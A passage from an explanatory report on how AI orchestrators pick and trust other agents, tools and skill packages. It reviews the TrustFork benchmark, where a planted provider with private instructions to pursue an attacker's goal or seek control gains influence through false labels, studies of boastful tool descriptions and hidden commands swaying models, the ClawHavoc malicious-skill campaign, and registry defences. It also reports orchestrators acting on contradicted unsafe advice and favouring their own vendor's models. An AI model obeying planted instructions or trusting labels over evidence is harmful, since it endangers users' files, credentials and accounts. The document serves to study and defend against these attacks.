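The saving is the share of the cost avoided by using the cheap model. The risk is the average of the cheap model's typical and worst loss of quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator sets δ higher if it cares more about cost. The caller should delegate if *D* is at least 0.15, keep the work if *D* is −0.15 or less, and otherwise decide for itself in each case. For the internal logic of a web application, the saving was 0.77 and the risk 0.34. With δ at 0.40, *D* is about 0.10, so the caller decides for itself. With δ at 0.75, *D* is about 0.49, so it delegates.

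With a profile and δ at 0.75, the expensive model scored 78.5 on building web applications, compared with 75.6 when it delegated without a profile and 70.2 when it worked alone. On command-line tasks it passed 60.9%, compared with 54.3% in both other conditions, a difference of three successes in 46 runs. With δ at 0.10 or 0.40, delegating with a profile did not beat delegating without one on either benchmark, so the benefit depends on δ, which the operator has to set by testing.

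### Preference for the same vendor

Some DecisionBench callers also favoured models from their own vendor. Four vendors each had two of the eleven models, so a caller from one of these vendors would pick the vendor's other model 10% of the time if it chose at random. GPT-5.5 chose GPT-5.4 in about 19 of its 52 delegations, 3.65 times the rate expected by chance. Gemini 3 Flash and the two DeepSeek models chose their vendor's other model between 1.5 and 1.9 times as often as chance. Anthropic's models showed no preference for each other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Gemini 3 Flash less often than chance.

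*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that GPT-5 sent most of its calls to GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, so callers may also choose the strongest model they can identify. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), which the next section examines, found that providers from the caller's own model family received about 20 percentage points more than an even share in two mixed groups.

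Choosing a sibling can be sensible. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 93% of the GAIA tasks, so Gemini 3 Flash had a good reason to send it research questions. To tell bias from good judgement, a researcher would have to compare siblings with equally capable models from other vendors. A caller's operator can take the simpler precaution of removing model and vendor names from the profiles, so that the caller has to choose by the pass rates.

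## TrustFork: when a provider's label outweighs the evidence

A caller that picks a provider by its name risks a poor answer if the provider only answers questions, but lasting damage if the provider can delete files or install software. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, which Xutao Mao, Rui Qian and colleagues published in September 2026, introduces TrustFork, a benchmark that tests whether orchestrators grant such access based on the evidence or on the provider's name.

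In each task, an orchestrator has four providers. It can't change any files itself, so every change goes through a provider it has authorised. One provider has private instructions to ignore risks, pursue an attacker's goal or seek control of the work, while the other three work for the user. The request is ordinary, such as summarising a web page or installing an add-on, but somebody has planted a harmful instruction or program in the material.

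The orchestrator sees a label for each provider. Depending on the task, the label shows the model's name, its tier (frontier or cheaper), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's family (models from the same company). These labels may be true or false, and in some tasks the orchestrator sees only the letters A to D. Some tasks require it to consult exactly two providers or all four, and others let it decide how many.

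Mao and colleagues ran 1,890 tasks on each of 16 systems. Each system combined one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses (the software through which a model calls tools and other agents). Of the 30,240 runs, 27,826 followed the consultation rule and counted as valid. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored them. In 92.7% of 96 sampled runs, it agreed with human experts on whether a risky provider had kept control despite a contradiction.

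### What changes along with a label

TrustFork separates bias from good judgement by changing a provider's label while the model behind it stays the same. If the provider then gets more work, its ability can't be the reason.

This reasoning requires everything else to stay the same, but in TrustFork the pool of providers can change too. The four providers may be copies of one model or models from different companies, and they may come from the orchestrator's tier or the other tier, which makes four kinds of pool. Each scenario has 63 tasks, exactly enough to cover every combination of seven ways of displaying identity, three risky goals and three consultation rules once, so each combination appears to have only one pool. Each way of displaying identity covers nine combinations, which can't be divided equally among four kinds of pool, so a comparison of true and false labels is partly a comparison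 of different pools.

Mao and colleagues illustrate the effect of model names with a pair of runs that also differed in the models in the pool and the position of the risky provider. In the run with true names, the pool consisted of frontier models, the risky provider was last, and the orchestrator never consulted it. In the other run, the names of two other providers were exchanged, the pool consisted of cheaper models, the risky provider was first, and the orchestrator gave it work. The weaker pool or the new position could explain the result as well as the names could.

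Reversing the family labels also changes how many providers have the favoured label. A pool of one relative and three outsiders now appears to contain three relatives and one outsider. An orchestrator that consults every apparent relative is then more likely to reach the risky provider just because it consults more providers.

### How false labels moved the work

The table shows how often the risky provider gained influence when the family labels were true and when they were reversed.

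| Influence of the risky provider | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator obtained its response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Orchestrator gave it a share of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Orchestrator adopted its advice | 55.4% | 70.4% |
| Its advice was the main basis for the decision | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Its advice governed what the orchestrator had done | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The near-tripling in the first row is the most striking result, but it is inconsistent with the other rows. An orchestrator can't adopt advice in 55.4% of tasks if it obtains that advice in only 25.9%. A third of the tasks also required it to consult all four providers, including the risky one, so the 25.9% figure should be at least 33%. The first row must use a narrower set of tasks or a stricter definition. The remaining rows suggest that false family labels raised the risky provider's influence by 7 to 15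 percentage points.

Swapping model names had a similar effect, raising adoption from 56.2% to 70.8%. False tiers mainly changed which provider the orchestrator called first. It called the risky provider first in 12.3% of tasks when the tiers were true and in 33.9% when they were reversed.

### Acting on contradicted advice

When evidence from another provider contradicted the risky response, orchestrators still adopted the response or let it govern their actions in 72.0% of runs, on average across the 16 systems. The table gives this failure rate for each system, followed by the average severity of the harm at the end of all its runs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

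| Orchestrator | OpenCode harness | OpenClaw harness | Pi harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48.6%; 20.5 | – | 55.4%; 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 75.1%; 27.6 | – | 53.1%; 23.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92.0%; 12.6 | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0%; 13.6 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0%; 17.9 | 66.7%; 13.4 | – |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1%; 34.3 | 57.7%; 36.5 | – |
| MiniMax-M3 | 77.7%; 17.6 | 48.0%; 16.7 | 65.3%; 20.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0%; 31.3 | 90.9%; 42.0 | 83.1%; 33.2 |

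False labels account for only part of these failures. The 72.0% covers every kind of label, including true and hidden ones. On tasks with contradicting evidence, orchestrators adopted the risky advice 58.0% of the time when model names were true and 69.9% when two names were swapped, so most of the problem would remain if every label were true.

The rate also includes runs in which the warning came too late. A run counts as a failure if the orchestrator adopted or carried out the risky response and some evidence contradicted that response, in either order. An orchestrator that acted before the evidence arrived should have checked first, but it didn't ignore a warning.

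The differences between systems may be less reliable than they look, because they may be based on few runs per system. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs in which a risky provider kept its authority after a contradiction. If these are the failures counted in the 72.0%, only about 1,050 runs contained such a contradiction, or roughly 66 per system.

Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6 had the highest failure rates under OpenCode but the least harm. This is possible because the failure rate covers only runs with a contradiction, while the harm score covers all runs. An orchestrator may also adopt advice without acting on it. In one run, Kimi-K3 relied mainly on the risky provider's report about an outside software repository but refused to copy the repository because other providers' checks had raised doubts.

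Luck can also limit the harm. In a run under GLM-5.2, one provider checked the syntax of an untrusted program without running it, and another checked it by running it. The orchestrator treated the second check as the better one. Running a malicious program would have set off the attack, but this program happened to be harmless.

Across the whole table, how often an orchestrator acts on contradicted advice (its failure rate) correlates only weakly with harm, at about 0.14, so an operator has to measure both. Mao and colleagues write that failure rates are highest in the systems with the least harm, which is true of the two Kimi systems but not of the table as a whole. MiniMax-M2.5 under OpenClaw had a failure rate of 90.9% and the most harm.

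### When a second opinion arrives

Consulting more providers was of limited help. When the orchestrator consulted all four providers and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available 84.0% of the time but determined the outcome only 25.0% of the time.

When the orchestrator had to consult all four providers instead of choosing how many to consult, it adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of the tasks where some provider gave it, down from 63.8%. But the share of tasks in which the risk carried through to the end fell by only about five points, from 28.6%. The extra responses often supported the risky one. Evidence against it rose from 16.2% to 35.2% of tasks, but evidence for it rose from 39.0% to 64.5%.

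When contradicting evidence changed the orchestrator's judgement before the first action, the risk carried through in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when the change came afterwards. Once a provider had completed a dangerous action, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases. If the contract planner lets one provider file a contract and asks another to review it later, the review will probably document any mistake but not undo it.

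Corrections from a different model family also seemed more effective. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 3.3% of tasks after a correction from another family, compared with 24.0% after one from its own. However, it had called the risky provider first in 61.2% of the tasks with a same-family correction and 23.6% of the others, so it may have favoured that provider more strongly in the same-family tasks from the start.

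### Three defences

Mao and colleagues tested three defences, all with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator:

- Anonymisation removed names, tiers and families from the labels and from the providers' replies.
- Attestation had the harness check which model was behind each label and certify it.
- Verification made the harness block each change to the files until the provider had carried out a fresh check that changed nothing.

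Anonymisation was the most consistent defence. It improved 20 of 24 scores (eight measures under each of three harnesses), mainly because orchestrators overlooked fewer risks and revised their choices more readily. But no defence reduced the final harm under every harness.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Anonymisation | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
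| Attestation | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Verification | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Attestation made the final harm worse in all three cases, though sometimes only slightly. It proves that a provider runs on the named model, but the danger in TrustFork comes from the provider's private instructions, which the certificate doesn't cover. Certification can therefore increase an orchestrator's trust in a provider that is still dangerous.

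Verification improved six of the eight measures under OpenCode and Pi, but only two under OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to how much evidence each harness passes back. Across all the orchestrators, a safer response was visible in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode, 51.3% under Pi and 20.0% under OpenClaw. These figures partly reflect the models, because each harness ran a different set, but a check can't help if its result never reaches the orchestrator. Verification also lengthened the average task under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds, while anonymisation lengthened it to 270.

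Hiding names still seems worthwhile, but an operator can't rely on it to prevent damage, and it leaves the description in place, which the provider's operator also wrote.

### Persuasive descriptions

The manipulated Agent Cards found on the open web suggest that some operators already write descriptions to influence the caller's model. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well this can work. For each of 258 requests that needed one tool, they added an identical tool with an edited description and ran the request with the tools in both orders. The table shows how often two models correctly used each version. The shares can add up to more than 100% because a model could call both.

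| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective tool, with a request to use it whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Claim of over 100,000 users | 57.9% / 45.0% | 38.2% / 37.8% |
| Six changes combined | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

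Adding one boastful sentence to a tool's description made both models use it more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool, and the combined changes raised this to more than eleven times. The sentence also increased tool use by all ten models in a wider comparison. The reasoning model o4-mini was the most susceptible; it used tools with the sentence 17 times as often as competing tools.

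Because the tools were identical, neither choice was wrong, and the models completed about as many requests correctly as before. A model with no other reason to choose may follow even a weak hint. For example, when the descriptions were also identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The experiment therefore shows that descriptions can change which of two equally good tools a model chooses, but not that they can lead it to choose a worse one.

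Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that the newer models GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini still responded to two of the edits from Faghih and colleagues. In the main experiment, Wang added praise with no checkable content, such as calling a tool world-class or popular with developers. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A precise, checkable specification raised the share by only 28 points for nano. A provider that publishes honest measurements may therefore gain less than a rival that praises its own tool.

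Praise made both models more likely to choose a tool whose only fault was a numerical limit too low for the job. Nano's rate rose from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, nano chose a praised tool with a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file in 80% of trials. Praise did not make either model choose a tool that lacked the region or language the task needed. Wang separated these two kinds of fault only after seeing the data, and the numerical cases covered just a few applications. Still, the results suggest that the planner might send a 60-page lease to a provider that reads only 20 pages, if the provider's description states that limit next to a promise of world-class service.

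Larger models are also affected. In a less controlled test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a sales-heavy description over a neutral one in 68% of trials, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 95%. A warning in the prompt that some tools were commercial partners reduced this effect only for Claude.

Wang also explains why providers would keep boasting even if it made none of them better off. In the experiments with nano, the four kinds of praise multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 23. If only one of two equal tools praises itself, it would get 23/24 of the requests, or 96%, and the other would get 4%. If both or neither do, each would get 50%. Whatever its rival does, a provider gains about 46 more requests out of every 100 by boasting, so it would stop only if the praise cost more than those requests were worth. Once everyone boasts, the result is again the pooling that Mittal describes.

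### A market where sellers reply

A caller that can question providers can learn more about them than it could from their descriptions alone. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's simulated market, customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked them about prices and services, and paid for an offer. Businesses' agents could put fake awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden commands in their descriptions.

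Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, although strong hidden commands swayed Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden commands often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. In the earlier experiment, a single boast had swayed GPT-4.1 when nothing else distinguished the tools. The model may have resisted here because it could ask about differences between the businesses, but the wording and tasks also differed.

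Every model favoured the first proposal it received, a weakness that no description caused. When several businesses sent proposals, the models accepted the first in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, Clause Digest would gain more from its cheap, fast model than a careful competitor would from reading the contract twice.

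More choice could make customers worse off. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted a larger number of unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers.

A caller's operator can remove some of these biases in software by collecting proposals until a deadline, then shuffling them before showing them to the model. A registry can similarly reduce bias from descriptions by replacing prose with separate fields for each limit and removing praise. When Wang did this, nano's correct choices on the numerical tasks rose from 49% to 88%. But the fields help only if their contents are true. Faghih and colleagues therefore propose giving models a record of how each tool has behaved in use. Other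 agents would supply the results, and a trusted third party or a decentralised system would combine them.

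## Skill registries: ClawHub and Agentic Resource Discovery

The contract planner could install a skill package to summarise indemnification clauses itself instead of hiring Clause Digest. A skill package is a downloadable bundle of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary prose, and the package may add scripts and other files. An agent installs a skill by copying it into a folder that its software reads (*@skills*, 2026). The agent at first sees only the names and descriptions of its skills, and opens the full instructions when a task seems to match. A poor description can therefore stop an agent from finding the right skill, as *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) points out.

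The same skill package can serve many agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026) found that nine of eleven coding agents supported SKILL.md packages, while eight supported MCP. An MCP server is a separate program that the agent calls, whereas a skill's text becomes part of the agent's instructions. This makes installing a skill riskier than delegating a task. Clause Digest sees only the contract that the planner sends it, but an installed skill has all of the planner's access. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill can use the agent's files, passwords and logged-in accounts without breaking into anything.

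### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to their email, calendars and messages. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gained hundreds of thousands of users within weeks of its release. Users share skills for it on ClawHub, a public registry. At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

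Around the start of February 2026, the security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent helped with the search, and researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills, about 12% of the registry, and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation and names that promised something popular, such as cryptocurrency tools (111 skills) or YouTube utilities (57). Another 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's own, to catch users who mistyped it. Each skill listed a "prerequisite" to install first, which was the malware. On Apple computers it stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

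Two of the other six skills are more troubling for a caller that relies on tests, because trying them on questions with known answers would have revealed nothing wrong. They searched a prediction market, as advertised, but the working code also contained a hidden command that gave an attacker control of the machine.

Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 by 16 February, but VPN Central reports that the security firm Antiy had already linked 1,184 to 12 accounts by 5 February. The two firms must have counted differently, perhaps because one included skills that ClawHub had removed. One account had published 677 of the skills Antiy counted, which suggests that a limit on uploads from new accounts would have slowed the campaign considerably.

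OpenClaw then had VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, scan every skill on ClawHub. The registry computes a hash of each package, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file, and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal has not analysed the package before, a language model processes the whole package, starting with SKILL.md, and summarises what the package does. ClawHub approves packages that the model rates as benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily.

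Having a model read the instructions is important because the ClawHavoc skills told users to download the malware rather than including it in the packages. A conventional virus scanner would have found only those written instructions. OpenClaw warns users that a skill can pass the scan and still be unsafe.

### How well the scanners work

ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). By then it displayed verdicts from three scanners: a code-analysis program, a language model and VirusTotal. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered.

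To find out which scanner was right, two annotators labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. They decided that 69 needed human review. After weighting the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimated that the best scanner had flagged 61% of such skills and the worst 22%. A scanner built to detect malware can be expected to miss some of them, because the annotators also flagged concerns such as privacy risks. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy from March, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

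Users had left no stars or comments on about 78% of skills, and even a star doesn't show that anyone has read the code. Yet 85% of the skills that the researchers could read mentioned some privileged ability, such as running commands or using passwords.

Scanning a package also can't show exactly what an agent will do with it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) had an agent follow the documentation of 39 skills in an isolated environment. Only two of the 144 commands it ran appeared word for word in the documentation, and about a third had a kind of effect that none of the documented code had. The study therefore added a gate that checks each command before it runs. A test of the gate used 53 skills that had passed ClawHub's scans even though their documentation included actions the gate forbids. The agent attempted a forbidden action in 23 cases, and the gate stopped it every time.

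### Comparing declarations with code

Other researchers have checked whether packages do what they declare. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, drew up a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files or contacting a server. For each skill, they compared the set *D* of capabilities declared in its metadata with the set *A* found in its code and instructions:

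undeclared = *A* \ *D*, unused = *D* \ *A*

For example, an indemnification skill might declare that it reads files and sends email when it actually reads files and contacts a server. Contacting a server would be an undeclared capability, and sending email would be an unused one. Conventional programs extracted the capabilities from code and structured fields, and a language model extracted them from prose.

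Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillConsist*, had two reviewers examine each skill independently and a third settle disagreements. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) studied skills from GitHub, including many that contained only documentation.

| Study | Sample | What counted as a mismatch | Skills with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 skills on ClawHub | Undeclared or unused capability | 80% (91% on a wider count) |
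| Meng and colleagues | ClawHub's 500 most-downloaded skills | Promise that the package breaks or contradicts, or undeclared behaviour | 52% |
| *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* | 488 skills on GitHub | Inconsistency in what the skill undertakes to do | 67% |

The rates differ partly because the studies define a declaration differently. If a server appears in a skill's instructions but not in its metadata, Wu and colleagues count it as undeclared, because they treat instructions as part of what the skill does. Meng and colleagues may count the same passage as a declaration. This may be why undeclared capabilities made up more than half of the mismatches in the first study but only 41 of 442 in the second, whose sample also included 133 packages from a security benchmark. Most of the mismatches that Meng and colleagues found were broken promises, which are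 a nuisance to a caller but not usually a threat.

Wu and colleagues attribute 81% of the mismatches they classified to oversight and 19% to hostile intent. Fixed rules and a language model predicted these labels, and a human check of 150 mismatches did not cover them. The method also doesn't record where data goes, so it can't distinguish a skill that contacts its own service from one that sends data to an attacker.

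The kind of mismatch is more informative than the number of mismatches. The classifier judged mismatches to be hostile in 96% of cases involving hidden attempts to control the agent's instructions, 56% of those involving credentials, and 10% of those involving files. A caller that rejected every skill with a mismatch would lose most of the registry, so it should concentrate on the first two kinds.

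Wu and colleagues also used the comparison to detect malicious skills. In a benchmark of 906 skills, their detector caught 93% of the malicious ones, but the researchers had generated most of these themselves. It caught only 64% of the 44 real ones.

Phones handle undeclared capabilities better, because an app can't use a permission it hasn't requested. The skill format has one field that resembles a permission list, but *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that the field doesn't restrict anything. Skill authors rarely declare permissions anyway. Of the 153,986 signs of privileged abilities that Xiong and Zhang detected, only 450 came from declared fields. *SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a permission list, modelled on Android's, that the agent's software would enforce. An indemnification skill that hadn't declared network access then couldn't contact a server. However, a skill with a good reason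 to use the network could still misuse it.

### One search under Agentic Resource Discovery

ClawHub stores other people's packages in one place. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), which Google announced in June 2026, leaves each package or agent with its publisher and standardises how callers find it. People from Google, Microsoft, GoDaddy and Hugging Face wrote the specification, which covers agents and MCP servers as well as skills. It is still a draft, and the details below come from the May 2026 version, *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026).

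A publisher places a catalogue at a fixed path on its own domain, `/.well-known/ai-catalog.json`. Registries crawl these catalogues much as search engines crawl web pages. This invented entry points to Clause Digest's Agent Card:

```json
{
  "identifier": "urn:ai:clausedigest.example:contracts:indemnity",
  "displayName": "Clause Digest",
  "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
  "url": "(secure web address of the Agent Card)",
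  "description": "Summarises key clauses in commercial contracts.",
  "representativeQueries": [
    "summarise the indemnification clauses in this lease",
    "who has to compensate whom under this contract"
  ],
  "trustManifest": {
    "identity": "did:web:clausedigest.example",
    "attestations": [
      {
        "type": "SOC2-Type2",
        "uri": "(address of the audit report)",
        "mediaType": "application/pdf"
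      }
    ],
    "signature": "(signature over the trust manifest)"
  }
}
```

Agentic Resource Discovery's *How to build a client* sets out what the planner's software would do:

1. It starts with a list of registries that the planner's operator allows, such as the company's own.
2. It sends one of them a description of the task in ordinary language, "summarise the indemnification clauses in a lease", and a filter that limits the results to A2A agents.
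3. The registry returns up to ten entries by default, each with a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matches the request. The specification forbids callers from treating this score as a rating of trust or safety.
4. If the company's registry has no suitable agent, it can refer the planner to other registries, which the planner then searches in the same way. The planner can instead ask the first registry to search the others and merge the results, or to search only its own index.
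5. The planner checks who published the entry it prefers.
6. It fetches the Agent Card and sends the contract to Clause Digest under A2A. ARD has no further part in the work.

Only the chosen entry needs to go into the planner's context window, which matters when there are thousands of agents to choose from. The planner's model also reads less text written by strangers. But the publisher writes the description and sample queries that the registry matches against the request, so boasting may influence the registry's ranking instead of the planner's model. The draft allows registries to use other evidence, such as usage patterns, but doesn't require it.

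Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* presents the freedom of registry operators to decide what callers can find as an advantage. A company's registry might return only agents that its staff have vetted, while a public one covers much of the web.

### Who published an entry, and whether it works

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
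| Domain in the identifier | Which domain the entry claims to come from | Whether the claim is true |
| Identity in the trust manifest | That the publisher controls that domain | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Signature | That nobody has altered the trust manifest | Whether its contents are true |
| Attestation | That a third party has audited, for example, the operator's data security | Whether the agent does its tasks correctly |
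| Provenance link | Where the publisher says the resource came from | Whether the original was any good |

None of these checks shows that an agent works. Agentic Resource Discovery's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* states that the protocol verifies nothing and leaves judgement to the registry and the caller. The format could carry better evidence, though, because an attestation's type is free text. An independent tester could publish Clause Digest's results on known contracts as an attestation, alongside the security audit.

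The signature covers only the trust manifest, so a dishonest registry could change the description or the address of the Agent Card without invalidating the signature. The planner should therefore compare the entry with the catalogue on the publisher's own domain. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* adds that a signature is weaker when its key is on the same website as the catalogue, because anyone who took over the site could replace both.

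ARD would have only partly hindered ClawHavoc. Attackers can't publish under a domain they don't control, but they can register a new one that looks like a well-known name. The specification also lets individual developers publish under GitHub's domain, followed by their account name. The domain then shows that the package is on GitHub, which was also true of some of the ClawHavoc malware. Protection would therefore depend on registries vetting what they list, which the ClawHub scans show is difficult at scale.

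### Shared vocabulary and different abilities

Registries help agents from different makers understand each other, even when they use different words. A search service can match a request for "foreign exchange" to an agent that lists "forex" because it compares meanings instead of exact words. For more precise requests, publishers can describe prices, languages or certifications in a shared vocabulary, and callers can filter by those terms. The August 2026 version of Agentic Resource Discovery's *ARD Specification* lets an entry state which published vocabularies its terms come from, so different industries can define their own terms without changing the protocol.

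Version pinning helps callers keep using the same version of a skill or agent. The directory that AGNTCY (2026) describes identifies each record by a hash of its content, so a caller that stores the identifier can later check whether the record has changed. For a skill package, a hash of all the files fixes the instructions and code that the planner tested, but not anything the skill downloads when it runs. For a remote agent such as Clause Digest, pinning the Agent Card fixes only the self-description, and the agent's model can still change.

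Agents that install the same skill package may still differ in ability. Xiong and Zhang point out that the same skill text can have different powers in different agents, because each agent's software decides which tools the skill may use. Performance also depends on the agent's model. If Clause Digest and a more careful competitor install the same version of an indemnification skill, both can truthfully advertise it under the same name and hash, but Clause Digest's cheap model may still mix up the parties. The planner therefore has to test the skill and the agent together.

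Names are even less reliable when the packages differ. *From Docs to Descriptions* found repeated tool names in about 73% of the MCP servers it studied. One tool called "search" might look through a law library, and another through a shopping site. An agent can use a shared vocabulary to tell these two apart, but not to judge whether a legal search tool is any good.

### Signed manifests and transparency logs

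Two research proposals would add stronger evidence to registries. The first, by Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, replaces an agent's list of skills with signed manifests. The distributor of a skill issues a credential for it that names one particular agent. The agent proves with a private key that it is the one named, so another agent can't copy the credential. A caller then checks four things:

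- whether a distributor it recognises issued the credential,
- whether the credential belongs to the agent presenting it,
- whether the skill needs only permissions that the agent has, and
- whether the credential is still current.

A separate identity card ties the agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in. Zou and colleagues write that an agent therefore can't advertise skills it does not hold. In this system, however, an agent holds a skill if it received it from a distributor, even if it can't perform it well. The paper describes a design and reports no experiments.

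The second proposal, *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), deals with unnoticed changes. Its system is modelled on the one that translates internet domain names into addresses. A root authority approves registries, registries enrol agents, and resolvers answer searches. Callers can choose among three levels of identity check. The basic level verifies the agent's certificates. The middle level also consults a transparency log, a record of registrations and certificates that exposes later tampering. The highest level checks that the certificate matches signed records for the agent's domain name.

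If a registry secretly replaced Clause Digest's certificate with an attacker's, anyone who compared the two certificates could detect the change from the log. A signed manifest alone might not reveal it if the attacker also had a valid credential. The log wouldn't stop Clause Digest from advertising a skill that no distributor had given it. InterSAGE is meant to prevent that, so the two proposals complement each other.

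In tests, Zhang and colleagues' prototype took an average of 58 milliseconds to register an agent and 25 to find one, and handled more than 29,000 searches per second. Identity checks could be fast enough for routine use, but these figures don't measure how well the agents do their work. Assessing that would require the log to record test results as well as certificates, as Mittal proposes. If testers had to register each test before running it, an operator couldn't repeat a test until its agent passed and then publish only the last result.

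## ERC-8004: a public record of agents' reputations

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents and their clients' opinions of their work in a public log on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can alter or delete an entry. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed the standard as a trust layer for A2A, and it went live on 29 January 2026. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that the standard now runs on more than twenty networks, although it is still a draft.

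### Three registries

| Registry | What an entry holds | Who may write it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner and a link to a registration file | Anyone may register an agent; only the owner or the owner's delegates may change the entry |
| Reputation | A number, up to two tags, and an optional link to a longer report | Anyone except the agent's owner and delegates |
| Validation | A fingerprint of a piece of work, and a validator's score from 0 to 100 | The owner or a delegate requests a check; only the validator they name may answer |

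The registration file is another self-description. It gives the agent's name, description and addresses, and can point to its Agent Card. A feedback entry can record almost any quantity. In SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, for example, the value 9977 with two decimal places means that a service was available 99.77% of the time.

An earlier version of Ethereum's specification required a provider to sign a permission before a client could review it. This would have kept out some strangers, but a provider could also have refused permission to a client it expected to complain. The current version does not require permission.

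To use all three registries, the contract planner would first look up Clause Digest's identity and check whether that identity had recently changed owners. It would then read the feedback on contract summaries, keeping only reviews from clients it trusted or with proof of payment, and look for validations of similar work. After delegating the task under A2A and paying, it would post a review with a reference to the payment. For now it would have to skip the validations. Singh reports that the Validation Registry's developers withdrew it for rework, and in September 2026 it was not part of the official deployment.

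### Checking a particular result

Singh recommends relying on feedback for cheap, frequent tasks and adding validation when a mistake would cost more. One form of validation is re-execution, in which a validator repeats the job and loses a deposit if it vouches for a false result. A developer describes a related system in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread. The worker posts a deposit with its result, and anyone may dispute the result for a limited time. If someone does, the two sides search for the step where their computations diverge, narrowing the search to an eighth of the remaining steps in each round. Eleven rounds are enough to reduce four billion steps to one. Checking that step takes little computation, and the losing side forfeits its deposit.

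Running a task again to check it suits calculations that give the same answer every time. Another contributor to the thread objected that an agent's output will never match exactly when someone runs it again. A validator could fix the random choices, or compare the meaning of two outputs instead of their wording, but comparing meaning requires judgement. Running Clause Digest's model again might also repeat its mistake.

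A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output, without anyone rerunning the model. Singh describes this as the strongest assurance but currently the most expensive, so it best suits small models used for high-value decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Attestation by secure hardware suits tasks where following the right procedure matters most, such as handling passwords.

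The planner would still want a lawyer to validate a contract summary, and the specification allows "trusted judges" as validators. But the provider chooses the validator, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, so the planner would also have to decide whether to trust that choice.

### Turning a track record into a number

ERC-8004 has no official score, so each caller must decide how to combine the reports. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a method that reduces to a short formula when every outcome is either good or bad:

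score = (good + 1) / (total + 2)

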